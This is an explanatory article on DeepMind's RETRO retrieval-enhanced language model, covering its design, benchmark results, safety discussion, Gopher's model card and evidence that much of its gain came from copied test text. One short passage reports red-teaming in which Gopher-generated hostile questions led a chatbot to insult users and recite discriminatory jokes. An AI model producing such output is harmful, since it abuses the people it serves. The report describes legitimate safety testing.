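# DeepMind's RETRO Paper (December 2021) and Its Safety Discussion

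## The December 2021 release and how RETRO works

RETRO, short for Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer, is a language model that searches a very large store of text while it predicts or generates text. DeepMind, the London AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, published it on 8 December 2021. Most language models of the time used only their trained weights and the prompt. RETRO also uses a retrieval database of text passages, up to 1.75 trillion tokens in total, which DeepMind filled from the same collection it used for training. In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) presented retrieval chiefly as a more efficient way to reach the performance of much larger models.

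The same design choice matters for safety. Concerns about language models repeating private or offensive material usually focus on what a model has memorized in its weights. RETRO can also retrieve its training text and copy from it while generating output. However, an operator can see which passages were retrieved and can remove a passage from the database without retraining the model. Borgeaud and colleagues therefore discuss privacy, toxicity and bias in a paper that is mostly about efficiency.

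### Some terms

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words that a program called a tokenizer converts into integers. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. A model with "7 billion parameters" has seven billion such numbers, which together encode what it has learned about language and the world, according to the University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows* page.

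Memorisation means that a model stores training text in those weights and can reproduce it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines it more precisely as the weights encoding a specific training sequence so that the model gives it very high probability and can sometimes output it.

Bits per byte measures prediction error on text, and lower is better. A model that scores 0.66 could in principle compress the test text to an average of 0.66 bits for each eight-bit byte.

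*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release each trained model with a model card, a one- or two-page record of its intended uses, its test results across different groups and conditions, and its ethical problems. A datasheet does the same job for a dataset. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a datasheet, and drew up questions about why someone made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it and what it is fit for.

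### Three papers on one day

DeepMind released RETRO as one of three papers announced together in *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021). The largest project was Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters and no retrieval. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes six models, from 44 million parameters up to Gopher, each trained on 300 billion tokens, and tests them on 152 tasks. Gopher beat the best earlier language model on about 81% of the tasks that allowed a comparison. Scale helped most with reading comprehension and fact-checking, and rather little with logic and mathematics. The training text came from a roughly 10.5-terabyte English version of MassiveText, DeepMind's collection of web pages, books, news, code and Wikipedia articles. The Gopher paper has a model card in its appendix.

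Rae and colleagues, who developed Gopher, already treated the reliance on model size as temporary. In discussing more efficient designs, they pointed to RETRO as a way to reduce the need to memorise knowledge in the weights. They said it matched GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, with less than a tenth of the training compute.

The second paper contains no new model. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, sorted 21 risks into six areas:

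- discrimination, exclusion and toxicity
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation harms
- malicious uses
- human-computer interaction harms, such as users trusting a chatbot too much
- automation, access and environmental harms

Weidinger and colleagues marked each risk as either observed or anticipated. They excluded harms from the training process (such as the working conditions of data annotators), risks that depend on capabilities several years away, and any weighing of risks against benefits. Their work ran from autumn 2020 to summer 2021 and covered language models in general. They attributed leaks of private data to its presence in the training set, and proposed better redaction or curation of that set, privacy-preserving training, and limits on access. With RETRO, the same data may also be in the retrieval database, in which case a developer has to clean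 both.

In the joint announcement, Rae and colleagues said that RETRO, the subject of the third paper, takes less energy to train and that people can more easily trace its outputs to sources in the training text.

### How the lookup works

DeepMind first built a database from a multilingual version of MassiveText, which had over five trillion tokens in ten languages. It cut the text into chunks of 64 tokens and ran each chunk through BERT, an earlier Google model that represents a passage as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Similar passages tend to get similar embeddings. The average of BERT's output over a chunk serves as its key, which is used for comparison in a search. The database stores each key with the chunk's text and the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document, 128 tokens in all.

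BERT stayed frozen, meaning that RETRO's training never altered it. If BERT had kept changing, the stored keys would have become obsolete and DeepMind would have had to recompute them repeatedly. In *RETRO*, their slides for the machine-learning conference ICML, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues give the number of keys as 30 billion and the size of the store as 700 times the Wikipedia text that earlier retrieval systems searched. Using chunks instead of single tokens made this scale practical. An earlier method, kNN-LM, keeps an embedding for every token and needs 15 terabytes for Wikipedia alone. RETRO's index takes 215 gigabytes for Wikipedia and 93 terabytes for all of MassiveText.

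When the model runs, it handles sequences of 2,048 tokens, which it splits into 32 chunks. For each chunk *C*, the system looks for the stored chunks *N* whose embeddings lie closest, by squared distance:

$$d(C,N) = \lVert \mathrm{BERT}(C) - \mathrm{BERT}(N) \rVert_2^2$$

The database chunks closest to an input chunk are its neighbours. An approximate search of the whole database takes about 10 milliseconds, which was too slow for training, so DeepMind computed all the neighbours beforehand and saved them with the training data. In training, each chunk gets two neighbours. With their continuations, these add up to 256 retrieved tokens per chunk, or about 8,000 for a sequence of 2,048 tokens.

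During training, the search discards any neighbour that comes from the same document as the text the model is learning to predict. The training text is itself in the database, so without this rule the best match for a chunk would often be the chunk itself, stored with the next 64 tokens of the document. Those are the tokens the model is supposed to predict, so it would learn to do little more than copy them. The search can still retrieve a copy of the text from a different document, such as a page on another website.

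A small two-layer transformer, called the encoder, then processes the retrieved text. Transformers are the standard neural networks for language, and their attention layers let each position in a text draw on information from other positions. In the encoder, each position can draw on both earlier and later text. The encoder also uses the main model's internal state for the chunk that triggered the search, so it can encode the same passage differently depending on the context.

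The main model uses the result through chunked cross-attention, a layer that DeepMind inserted in roughly every third block of the network. At each token position, the layer compares the model's current state with all the encoded tokens of the relevant neighbours, gives each a weight, and mixes in a weighted sum of them. The delicate part is deciding which neighbours are relevant. To find neighbours for a chunk, the system needs the whole chunk, so those neighbours cannot help to predict it. They can only help with the text that comes afterwards. In symbols, with *l* = 32 chunks of *m* = 64 tokens, the model maximises

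$$L(X)=\sum_{u=1}^{l}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(x_{(u-1)m+i}\,\big|\,\text{earlier tokens},\ \text{neighbours of chunks before } u\big)$$

where ℓ is the log-probability that it gives to the correct token. The first chunk gets no help from retrieval at all. Within the cross-attention layer each chunk has access only to the neighbours of the chunk just before it, though information from older neighbours can still travel forward through the model's ordinary self-attention.

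The continuations should matter more than the matching passages, because the model's task is to predict what comes next. Borgeaud and colleagues tested this on a small version of the model. The matching passages alone gave 22% of the improvement from retrieval, and the continuations alone gave 56%.

### The beaver prompt

One of the paper's samples starts from "Beavers are interesting animals that live near rivers. They build". The prompt counts as the first chunk. BERT computes its embedding, and the search returns two passages. One describes the lodges beavers build in ponds and the herons that nest in the drowned trees there. The other, in the style of a children's reader, describes how beavers block streams and compares their tails to rudders. RETRO encodes both passages and generates a second chunk, in which beavers fell trees with their strong teeth and jaws. This chunk becomes the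 next query, which returns two more passages about gnawing and dam-building, and the model uses them to write a third chunk.

The third chunk mentions tails that steer. That detail was in a passage retrieved for the prompt, two chunks earlier. The model may have carried it forward through self-attention, or it may already have stored it in its weights.

DeepMind could also run the trained model without its database. The paper calls this setting RETRO[Off] and the setting with the database RETRO[On]. The RETRO[Off] sample moves from beavers to frogs, golden retrievers, kangaroos and meerkats, while the RETRO[On] sample stays on beavers throughout. But the blog post of the same title by Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) attributes the first sample to the baseline, an ordinary transformer of similar size that DeepMind trained for comparison.

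The RETRO[On] sample stays on topic but contains errors. It calls beavers' houses dams, although both passages retrieved for the prompt call them lodges. Later the output describes beavers gnawing rocks, apparently combining parts of a retrieved passage in which they pick up rocks and gnaw trees. The researchers also chose the prompt themselves. The sample illustrates how the mechanism works, but it is weak evidence for their broader claim that retrieval reduces hallucinations (fluent but false output).

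### Scale and results

DeepMind trained RETRO in four sizes, from 172 million to 7.5 billion parameters (excluding token embeddings), on about 419 billion tokens each. The models retrieved from a database of 600 billion tokens during training and 1.75 trillion during evaluation. The larger database contained all of DeepMind's multilingual MassiveText dataset, except that it included only 4% of the books. RETRO doesn't need retraining when the database grows, so an operator can also change the database's contents later.

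The scores below are in bits per byte on C4, a collection of cleaned web text.

| RETRO parameters | Parameters of matching baseline | Baseline | RETRO[Off] | RETRO[On] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 172 million | 132 million | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 425 million | 368 million | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 1.3 billion | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 7.5 billion | 7.0 billion | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

RETRO performs about as well as an ordinary model when retrieval is off. With retrieval on, its 425-million-parameter version slightly outperforms a seven-billion-parameter baseline. Borgeaud and colleagues estimated that retrieval generally helps about as much as making the model ten times larger. They also added retrieval to an existing transformer by freezing its weights and training only the encoder and the new cross-attention layers. This took 3% as many sequences as the original training, and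 the result performed nearly as well as a RETRO model trained from scratch.

Database size matters a great deal on this test, and most of the benefit comes only at large sizes. With 9 billion tokens to search, the largest model scores 0.77, hardly better than with no database. It reaches 0.74 with 360 billion, 0.71 with 900 billion, and 0.66 with the full database. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite pattern in models of up to 3 billion parameters. On question-answering and reasoning benchmarks, a database with one token per model parameter already gave a median of 91% of the largest gain. The two studies measure different things, which probably explains much of the difference. A model can predict a web page's text better if it finds a near-copy, and a larger database is more likely to contain one. Some of RETRO's gain does come from this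 kind of overlap between test text and database. Singh and colleagues also found that searching text a model had already trained on, as RETRO does, kept 72–92% of the gain from searching unseen text, which favors DeepMind's design.

The comparison that drew the most attention used the Pile, a standard benchmark of text from many sources. DeepMind left out two of its parts, the Enron emails and a set of YouTube subtitles, because of legal and ethical concerns. On the 16 subsets it reported, the 7.5-billion-parameter RETRO had a lower error than Gopher on nine, with about one thirty-seventh of the parameters. Measuring error in bits per byte makes the two models comparable despite their different tokenizers, which have vocabularies of 128,000 tokens for RETRO and 32,000 for Gopher. RETRO's widest margins were on older books from Project Gutenberg (0.400 against 0.652) and computer code from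 GitHub (0.199 against 0.367). Gopher did better on scientific preprints, mathematics problems, patent texts, film subtitles and three other subsets.

Retrieval barely helped with the mathematics problems or with chat logs from the Ubuntu software community. Borgeaud and colleagues wrote that RETRO did not beat its baseline on either, but the paper's table shows it slightly ahead on both. They suspected that the search was not finding useful neighbours for that material.

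On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with short answers, RETRO gave the exact answer 45.5% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter baseline, working "closed book" with no passages to consult, scored 30.4%. The best rival that DeepMind listed, a version of a system called Fusion-in-Decoder, reached 54.7%. RETRO did not use its ordinary BERT search for this test. The researchers fine-tuned the model for the task and gave it 20 Wikipedia passages per question from DPR, a separate search system built for question answering. The 15-point lead over the baseline therefore shows that RETRO can use good passages when it gets them, but not how often its own search would find them. Borgeaud and colleagues guessed that RETRO fell short of Fusion-in-Decoder because it relies too little on its encoder's output, and suggested that future work force it to rely on that output more.

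These results are from 2021, and the models compared are long out of date. The method has changed too. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the current default as placing retrieved passages in a model's prompt without changing its weights or architecture. This works with any model that accepts a long enough prompt, whereas RETRO's cross-attention has to be part of the network. In the newer agentic systems they review, the model determines as it works whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, instead of retrieving on a fixed schedule every 64 tokens as RETRO does.

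## What DeepMind said about safety, and which model got a model card

DeepMind's researchers discussed RETRO's safety in five paragraphs of the paper, under the heading "Privacy, safety and fairness". They started from dangers that others had already described for language models in general: memorisation of training data, high training costs, outdated knowledge, bias and toxic output. They then considered whether retrieval makes each of these better or worse, and often concluded that it could do both. They did not measure toxicity, bias or privacy, although some of the paper's other results bear on their arguments.

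### Privacy

Borgeaud and colleagues wrote that retrieval adds to the privacy problem of memorisation, because RETRO can also copy text directly from its database. In their samples, RETRO[On] continued the opening scene of *Hamlet* almost word for word from its first lines, and produced a long run of correct digits of pi after being given the first hundred decimals. In both cases, the retrieved passages contained the text. The researchers present these samples as evidence that retrieval makes output more factual, which is fair for Shakespeare, but the same mechanism would also let the model copy someone's home address from a retrieved page.

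The RETRO paper's main remedy for privacy risks is to delete private data from the retrieval database. It also suggests training the weights with differential privacy and adding private data only through the database.

Deleting text from the database doesn't change the model's weights. DeepMind trained those weights on the same corpus, and the model works well without the database. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the largest RETRO model scores 70% with retrieval turned off (RETRO[Off]), compared with 69% for its baseline. Ordinary language models memorise some of their training text, so RETRO probably does too. The problem is clearest for the existing transformers to which DeepMind added retrieval, because their frozen weights still hold whatever they had memorised before.

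Average scores can't show how much text the weights hold, though. In the samples, RETRO[Off] made up dialogue for *Hamlet* and went wrong two digits after the end of the pi prompt, even though both texts are common on the web. This is mild evidence that the weights hold less verbatim text than one might fear, but there was only one sample per prompt, and nobody was trying to extract memorized text.

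Deletion may work well for much of the database. It holds more than four times as many tokens as RETRO trained on, so at least three quarters of it is text that RETRO was never trained to predict. Deleting a passage from that part could be a full remedy if no other copy exists, but often one does. Both passages that the search returned for the *Hamlet* prompt contain the same scene in different formatting, so deleting one would leave the other. Rae and colleagues note in their datasheet for MassiveText that they removed duplicate documents but that a lot of repetition remains among paragraphs and sentences.

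Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result of a computation. A training procedure *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

With ε = 0.1, adding or removing a record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.1, plus a small allowance δ. Someone who examines the trained model's weights can therefore learn very little about whether the record was in the data. Borgeaud and colleagues cite a 2016 method by Abadi and colleagues that does this for neural networks by capping each training example's influence on each update and adding random noise.

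Borgeaud and colleagues wrote that differentially private training "could guarantee that no private information is stored in the model weights". The definition of differential privacy doesn't guarantee that much. It limits the effect of a single record, and for text that appears in *k* records the limit loosens to a factor of $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With ε = 1 and ten copies, that factor is about 22,000, which is no protection in practice.

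When a model retrieves text during training, a document can be a training example and also a neighbour for many other examples, so capping the influence of each example doesn't cap the influence of the document. A developer could avoid this by retrieving only public text during training, but Borgeaud and colleagues do not discuss the issue.

Model size was another obstacle to private training in 2021. Rae and colleagues cited the private training of a BERT model with 340 million parameters and the private fine-tuning of models with up to 1.5 billion, while the largest RETRO model has 7.5 billion.

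The suggestion to add private data through the database is more practical. A company could attach its own records to a model that had never trained on them, and detach them later. But while the records are attached, anyone who can query the model may be able to get it to copy them, so the company would still need to control who can query which database.

### Toxicity and bias

If some training text turns out to cause toxic or biased output, an operator can filter that text out of the database. Borgeaud and colleagues claimed only that this "allows for some correction". They warned that without careful analysis retrieval may amplify biases in the training data, and that the way the system selects passages can add bias. They called for more research on toxicity and bias.

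The warning seems right. Because the search retrieves passages similar to the prompt, a hostile prompt will probably bring back hostile text for the model to copy. Filtering the database, like deletion, does not change the model's weights.

Rae and colleagues kept toxic text in the MassiveText training data partly because a model needs to have seen abuse to recognise it. They were also concerned that filtering can introduce new biases against marginalised groups. RETRO would allow a compromise, with toxic text in the training data but not in the database, though DeepMind did not test this.

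### Updating the database and tracing outputs

Retraining a large model to add new information, languages or social norms is very expensive. Borgeaud and colleagues suggested that updating the database may be enough. They said this would be orders of magnitude cheaper but gave no figures.

The facts RETRO retrieves can be out of date. One of the paper's examples is a Wikipedia article about the 2020 Summer Paralympics, in a version from after the pandemic had delayed the Games to 2021. The passages RETRO retrieved were older than the delay and gave the original dates, 25 August to 6 September 2020. They helped RETRO predict the article, which also mentions those dates, but a user who asked when the Games took place could have received the wrong year.

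Adding newer passages would be the obvious fix, but DeepMind did not test how reliably it would work. The model's weights may also contain the old dates, and the researchers suspected that RETRO relies too little on retrieved text when it answers questions. Supporting new languages is even harder, because a model can make little use of passages in a language it has barely trained on.

The last benefit Borgeaud and colleagues describe is that people can inspect and change the neighbours behind an output. The paper's samples use colour to mark the words an output shares with its neighbours. This overlap suggests a source but doesn't prove the model used it, because the model could have produced the same words from its weights, and common phrases will overlap anyway.

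For existing articles, DeepMind used a better test, comparing how well RETRO[On] and RETRO[Off] predict each token. If a name becomes much easier to predict with retrieval on, the retrieved text caused the improvement. When several neighbours contain the name, the test doesn't show which one mattered.

Even a neighbour that the model used may not support the statement. In a test article about the 2021 All-Ireland football final between Tyrone and Mayo, retrieval made "Tyrone" much easier to predict, apparently because a neighbour about the 2018 final mentions the team. In an article about the novel *Great Circle*, retrieval helped the model predict the name of the magazine *Publishers Weekly*, which appears in the neighbours' accounts of how critics received other books. Both names were correct, but someone who checked the neighbours would read about a different match and different books,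 and would still need another source for the facts.

### No model card for RETRO

DeepMind took one precaution in its experiments by leaving the Enron emails and the YouTube subtitles out of its Pile tests, though this did not remove anything from the retrieval database. Borgeaud and colleagues cited legal and ethical concerns but did not say which applied to which dataset. The Enron collection consists of real employees' emails, so privacy was probably one concern. Rae and colleagues also tested Gopher on only part of the Pile, but they cited licensing restrictions.

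The third version of the RETRO preprint, dated 7 February 2022, has no model card. Its six appendices cover the datasets, the architecture, training settings, comparisons of design choices, sample texts and further results. The abstract Borgeaud and colleagues published in the ICML proceedings that July describes only the method and its performance.

The model card that DeepMind released in December 2021 is for Gopher, not RETRO. It could be mistaken for RETRO's because RETRO's first author, Sebastian Borgeaud, was one of the three people credited with Gopher's model card and datasheet.

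### Gopher's model card

According to its model card, Gopher is intended for research by DeepMind's own researchers. This includes work on applications such as translation, on fairness and safety, on the limits of current models, and on how language models might contribute to artificial general intelligence. The card rules out releasing Gopher publicly or using it to generate text in harmful or deceitful settings. It also rules out using Gopher to inform decisions "central to human life or flourishing", or in downstream applications without further safety and fairness measures.

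In Gopher's model card, DeepMind said it had filtered sexually explicit material out of the training data but left in racist, sexist and otherwise harmful text, and that the data probably also contains personal information. It singled out deliberately spreading false information and generating abusive text as especially dangerous uses. DeepMind also acknowledged gaps in its testing. It had the resources to train Gopher only once, some of the tests relied on classifiers with known biases, and it did not examine combinations of attributes such as race and gender.

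In the datasheet, DeepMind answers "No" to the question of whether the dataset contains anything that might be considered confidential. Confidential and personal information are not quite the same, but that answer is hard to believe for a dataset this large, much of it from the web. DeepMind also states that it conducted no ethical review of the collection. These answers matter more for RETRO than for Gopher, because RETRO can retrieve the text itself.

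### What DeepMind measured on Gopher

Rae and colleagues used RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of 100,000 prompts from English web text, to test how toxic the models' output was. They generated 25 continuations for each prompt in a 10% sample, or about 250,000 per model. They then scored each continuation with Perspective API, a commercial classifier whose definition of toxicity is rudeness or disrespect likely to make someone leave a discussion.

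More toxic prompts led to more toxic continuations. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to about 7.1 billion parameters, where it levelled off. Without a prompt, toxicity was low, did not rise with size, and was slightly below the level in the training data. RETRO's largest version is just above 7.1 billion parameters, so if its weights behave like those of an ordinary model, it would mirror a toxic prompt about as strongly as Gopher does, even before any retrieved text has an effect.

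Larger models were also better at detecting toxic comments. With 20 labelled examples in its prompt, Gopher reached an AUC of about 0.76, while the smaller models scored around 0.5 or lower. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Gopher's classifications were also biased against some groups.

Instructions helped somewhat. When the researchers prompted Gopher to act as a respectful, polite and inclusive chatbot, toxicity no longer rose with model size. In parallel work, Perez and colleagues used Gopher to write hostile questions for this chatbot. In response, the chatbot insulted the user and recited discriminatory jokes from its training data.

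Every model predicted tweets in African American English less well than tweets in White-aligned English, and the gap did not close as the models grew. The bias measurements were also sensitive to small changes in wording. In a test of which occupations the models associated with men or women, replacing "was" with "is" in the prompt changed the measured bias.

Rae and colleagues argued that developers may do better to address many harms after pre-training, through fine-tuning, monitoring, staged release and guidelines for particular applications. Mistakes in pre-training take a long time to correct, and the right behaviour depends on the application. For example, a chatbot should avoid abusive language, but a translation system may need to preserve it.

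The Gopher paper lists leaks of private information among the harms that developers can tackle during pre-training. Deleting passages from RETRO's database would move part of that work to a later stage, where it is quicker. The Gopher paper's discussion doesn't include this option and mentions RETRO only for its efficiency and its ten languages. It does caution that whether a harm is best handled downstream is an empirical question, and that if the downstream remedy fails, the mistake stays until someone retrains the model. By that standard, the remedies in the RETRO paper were still untested proposals.

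### Two versions of MassiveText

In Gopher's datasheet, DeepMind lists RETRO's models among those that used the dataset. It also advises against using the dataset to train multilingual models, because the text is almost all English. DeepMind trained RETRO on a different version of the dataset.

| | Gopher's version (billion tokens) | RETRO's version (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 688 | 978 |
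| Books | 560 | 3,424 |
| News | 676 | 237 |
| Code | 422 | 375 |
| Wikipedia | 4 | 13 |
| Total | 2,350 | 5,026 |
| Share in languages other than English | under 1% | about 10% |

The two models' different tokenizers explain only a little of the gap. Both versions contain between 142 and 143 million code files, and RETRO's token count for them is 11% lower. But the number of books rose from 4 million to 20 million, and the number of news articles fell from 1.1 billion to about 400 million.

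Languages other than English make up about 29% of the text that RETRO can retrieve, a larger share than in the dataset as a whole, because the retrieval database leaves out nearly all of the books, which are in English. Gopher's toxicity tests used English prompts, so they don't show what RETRO might retrieve from the Russian, Chinese or Urdu passages. Borgeaud and colleagues list the number of documents and tokens in each language in their version of MassiveText, and how often training drew on them. For a full description and analysis of the dataset, they refer readers to the Gopher paper, which covers the English version.

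## How much of RETRO's gain came from text it had already seen

Test-set leakage means that text used to test a model is also in its training data or retrieval database. It inflates scores because the model can repeat text it has already seen. RETRO can copy text both here and in private-data disclosure, but the two problems are separate, since leaked test text can be public, such as a Wikipedia article.

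An ordinary model benefits from leaked text only if it learned something from that text during training. RETRO can also look the text up during the test.

### DeepMind's first filter

DeepMind removed every training document that was too similar to a test document. To compare two documents, it took the set of all runs of 13 consecutive tokens in each, *A* and *B*, and estimated their Jaccard similarity:

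$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Identical documents score 1, and documents with no run in common score 0. DeepMind removed training documents that scored 0.8 or higher. For Wikitext103, a standard test set of Wikipedia articles, it also deleted the test articles from its own copy of Wikipedia.

This filter catches copies of whole documents but misses partial copies. If a web page reuses only the first tenth of an article, the score can't exceed about 0.1. Small edits also lower the score quickly, because one changed token breaks 13 runs. Two copies that differ in one token out of every 50 score only about 0.59.

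For example, C4 contained web pages with nearly the same introduction as the Wikitext103 article on the actor Daniel Radcliffe. After RETRO processed the article's first 64 tokens, the search returned two of these pages, and their continuations contained almost all of the next 64 tokens. The same happened with the third 64-token chunk. The differences were trivial, such as "television movie" in one page where the article has "television film". Borgeaud and colleagues point out that RETRO's error fell dramatically on the second and third chunks.

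Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, found the same weakness when they built a public database of 1.4 trillion tokens. To catch near-identical documents, they also had to remove any that shared 32 consecutive words with the test text.

### Measuring the remaining overlap

Borgeaud and colleagues therefore measured how much the remaining copies mattered. They split the test text into chunks of up to 64 tokens and found each chunk's ten nearest neighbours in the training data. They then took the longest run of tokens that the chunk shared with any of these neighbours. If that run has *s* tokens and the chunk has *m*, the overlap is

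$$r=\frac{s}{m}$$

A 64-token chunk that shares a run of 48 tokens has *r* = 0.75, and one that shares a run of 8 has *r* = 0.125. The next step is to compute bits per byte using only the chunks with overlap at or below a threshold α:

$$\mathrm{bpb}(\alpha)=\frac{\sum_{C:\,r(C)\le\alpha}\text{loss}(C)}{\sum_{C:\,r(C)\le\alpha}\text{bytes}(C)}$$

Here the loss is the model's total prediction error on a chunk, in bits. With α = 1 every chunk counts, which gives the ordinary score. With α = 0.125 the second chunk in the example still counts, but the first does not.

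The method works for any language model, so DeepMind also applied it to the baseline. On C4 and Wikitext103, both models did better as the threshold rose and let in more copied text, but RETRO improved faster. RETRO also beat the baseline at every threshold down to 0.125, and the results on the Pile were similar. Borgeaud and colleagues concluded that RETRO can both copy retrieved text and generalise from it, and that "only a modest fraction of the gains" came from test-set leakage.

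The RETRO paper plots the filtered results as curves but doesn't state what fraction of the gain came from text the model had already seen. Its overlap measure, *r*, is the longest run of tokens a chunk shares with a neighbour, divided by the chunk's length, so it misses any other runs they share. A chunk could share eight separate seven-token runs with a neighbour, or 56 of its 64 tokens, and *r* would still be only 0.11.

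### Four test sets compared

The unfiltered scores provide a rough check, because the test sets differ greatly in how much they overlap with DeepMind's data. Borgeaud and colleagues report Wikitext103 results in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. The largest model's perplexity fell from 10.40 with retrieval off to 2.22 with retrieval on, which corresponds to a fall in loss from about 2.34 to 0.80. Bits per byte measures the same kind of loss in different units, so percentage reductions in the two can be compared.

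| Test text | Loss, RETRO[Off] | Loss, RETRO[On] | Reduction | Overlap with DeepMind's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext103 (per token) | 2.34 | 0.80 | 66% | Many copied chunks |
| C4 (bits per byte) | 0.78 | 0.66 | 15% | Some |
| Wikipedia, September 2021 (bits per byte) | 0.65 | 0.61 | 6% | Almost none |
| Curation Corpus (bits per byte) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 2% | Almost none |

The gain is largest where the overlap is largest. Curation Corpus, a set of articles with summaries, is a special case. DeepMind gave the model each full article and scored it only on the summary, so even perfect retrieval could have added little.

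The September 2021 set is a better test of how RETRO handles new text. It contains 23 Wikipedia articles created or heavily edited after DeepMind had collected its data, including those on the Paralympics, the All-Ireland final and *Great Circle*. DeepMind left out articles that overlapped heavily with its training text. The sample is small, and some of the articles existed in earlier versions, but very little of the text could have been in DeepMind's data.

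Wikitext103 also consists of Wikipedia articles, yet RETRO's gain on it is about ten times as large as on the September articles. If the September articles are a fair guide to what retrieval does for new Wikipedia text, roughly nine tenths of the gain on Wikitext103 came from copies. That share is too large to call "modest", and Borgeaud and colleagues do say that leakage was part of the reason for their very low perplexities on Wikitext103. The share is harder to estimate for C4, because retrieval may help web pages and Wikipedia articles to different degrees.

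A smaller experiment also suggests that some of the gain came from copied text. DeepMind trained a model on Wikitext103 itself, added retrieval, and tried several databases. Searching only Wikipedia, without the test articles, reduced the loss by about 5%. Searching all of MassiveText, which included websites that had copied those articles, reduced it by 62%. MassiveText was also more than 400 times larger, so copies may not explain the whole difference.

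The estimate that retrieval helps as much as a tenfold increase in model size looks too high for new text. On C4, the 425-million-parameter RETRO beat a seven-billion-parameter baseline. But on the September articles, each of the three smaller RETRO models did slightly worse than the next larger baseline, which had only two to five times as many parameters.

### A rebuilt RETRO

DeepMind did not release RETRO or its dataset. Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, rebuilt the 425-million-parameter version from the published description. They put together 52 billion tokens of web pages, news, code, books and Wikipedia articles for both training and retrieval. Turning retrieval on reduced the loss by 11% overall, by 42% on code from GitHub and by 3% on Wikipedia.

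They then looked at which tokens the gain came from. For each token in the test text, they measured *n*, the length of the longest run of tokens that ends with that token and also appears in a retrieved passage. Suppose the test text is "played at Croke Park in Dublin" and a retrieved passage contains "held at Croke Park in 2018". If each word is one token, "Croke" has *n* = 2, "Park" has 3 and "in" has 4. "Dublin" has *n* = 0, unless it appears elsewhere in the retrieved text.

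At an overlap of *n* = 5, the model's loss was 6% of its loss on tokens with no overlap. Retrieval helped on balance at every level of overlap above zero, and from *n* = 3 upwards it almost never made predictions worse. With no overlap, it made them slightly worse on balance. Norlund and colleagues concluded that the gains come "almost exclusively" from copying. This weakens DeepMind's argument from the 0.125 threshold, because that threshold still allows runs of eight tokens, and much shorter runs already help a lot.

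But overlap can occur without leakage. In DeepMind's All-Ireland example, "Tyrone" would count as an overlapping token because a passage about an earlier final contains the name, even though the test article itself had not leaked. RETRO found a plausible name in related text, which is what retrieval is for, and any name or date it looks up counts as overlap in this analysis.

The analysis also sorts tokens by whether they appear in the retrieved text. A model that favours words from that text will predict better when the next word is there and worse when it isn't, even if it chooses sensibly. So Norlund and colleagues show that RETRO gains mainly by reusing retrieved words, but they don't show that most of the gain comes from test-set leakage. The result does count against DeepMind's more ambitious claim that RETRO generalises by combining retrieved text with knowledge stored in its weights.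 If RETRO did this well, retrieval should also help it predict words that the passages don't contain.

The experiment's database had only about 2.5% as many tokens as DeepMind's, and the researchers lacked the resources to train a separate baseline, so they compared the model with its own RETRO[Off] setting. The lack of a separate baseline probably matters little, since DeepMind's baseline and RETRO[Off] scored almost the same. The size of the database matters more, because a larger one contains more exact copies but also more passages that are merely related, and it is hard to say which would have the greater effect.

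Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023), in *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, worked at a larger scale, with models of up to 9.5 billion parameters and a database of 330 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained models without retrieval on the same text. At 1.5 billion parameters, retrieval cut perplexity from 10.18 to 8.10, which lowered loss by about 10%. This is close to Norlund and colleagues' overall figure, but it doesn't show where the gain came from.

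### Searching for shared words

If RETRO mostly reuses words, a search that finds passages with more words in common should help it more. Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023) tested this on a rebuilt RETRO in *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*. They first found that the gain on each chunk correlated more strongly with the number of tokens shared with the retrieved text (0.49) than with the similarity between embeddings (0.33).

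They then replaced the embedding search with BM25, a method from the 1990s that ranks passages by the words they share with a query and gives more weight to rare words. They changed nothing else and did not retrain the model. Perplexity was 14.00 without retrieval, 10.87 with the embedding search and 8.95 with BM25. Retrieval therefore reduced loss by about 10% with the embedding search and 17% with BM25. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because the researchers changed the search directly and measured the effect. However, they measured only how well the model predicts existing text, and BM25 is also good at finding copies of that text.

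Overlap matters during training too. In *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency*, Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025) added RETRO's retrieval layers to an existing 345-million-parameter model. They trained several versions, each with a different limit on how many tokens a neighbour could share with the 64-token input chunk, and removed the limit at test time.

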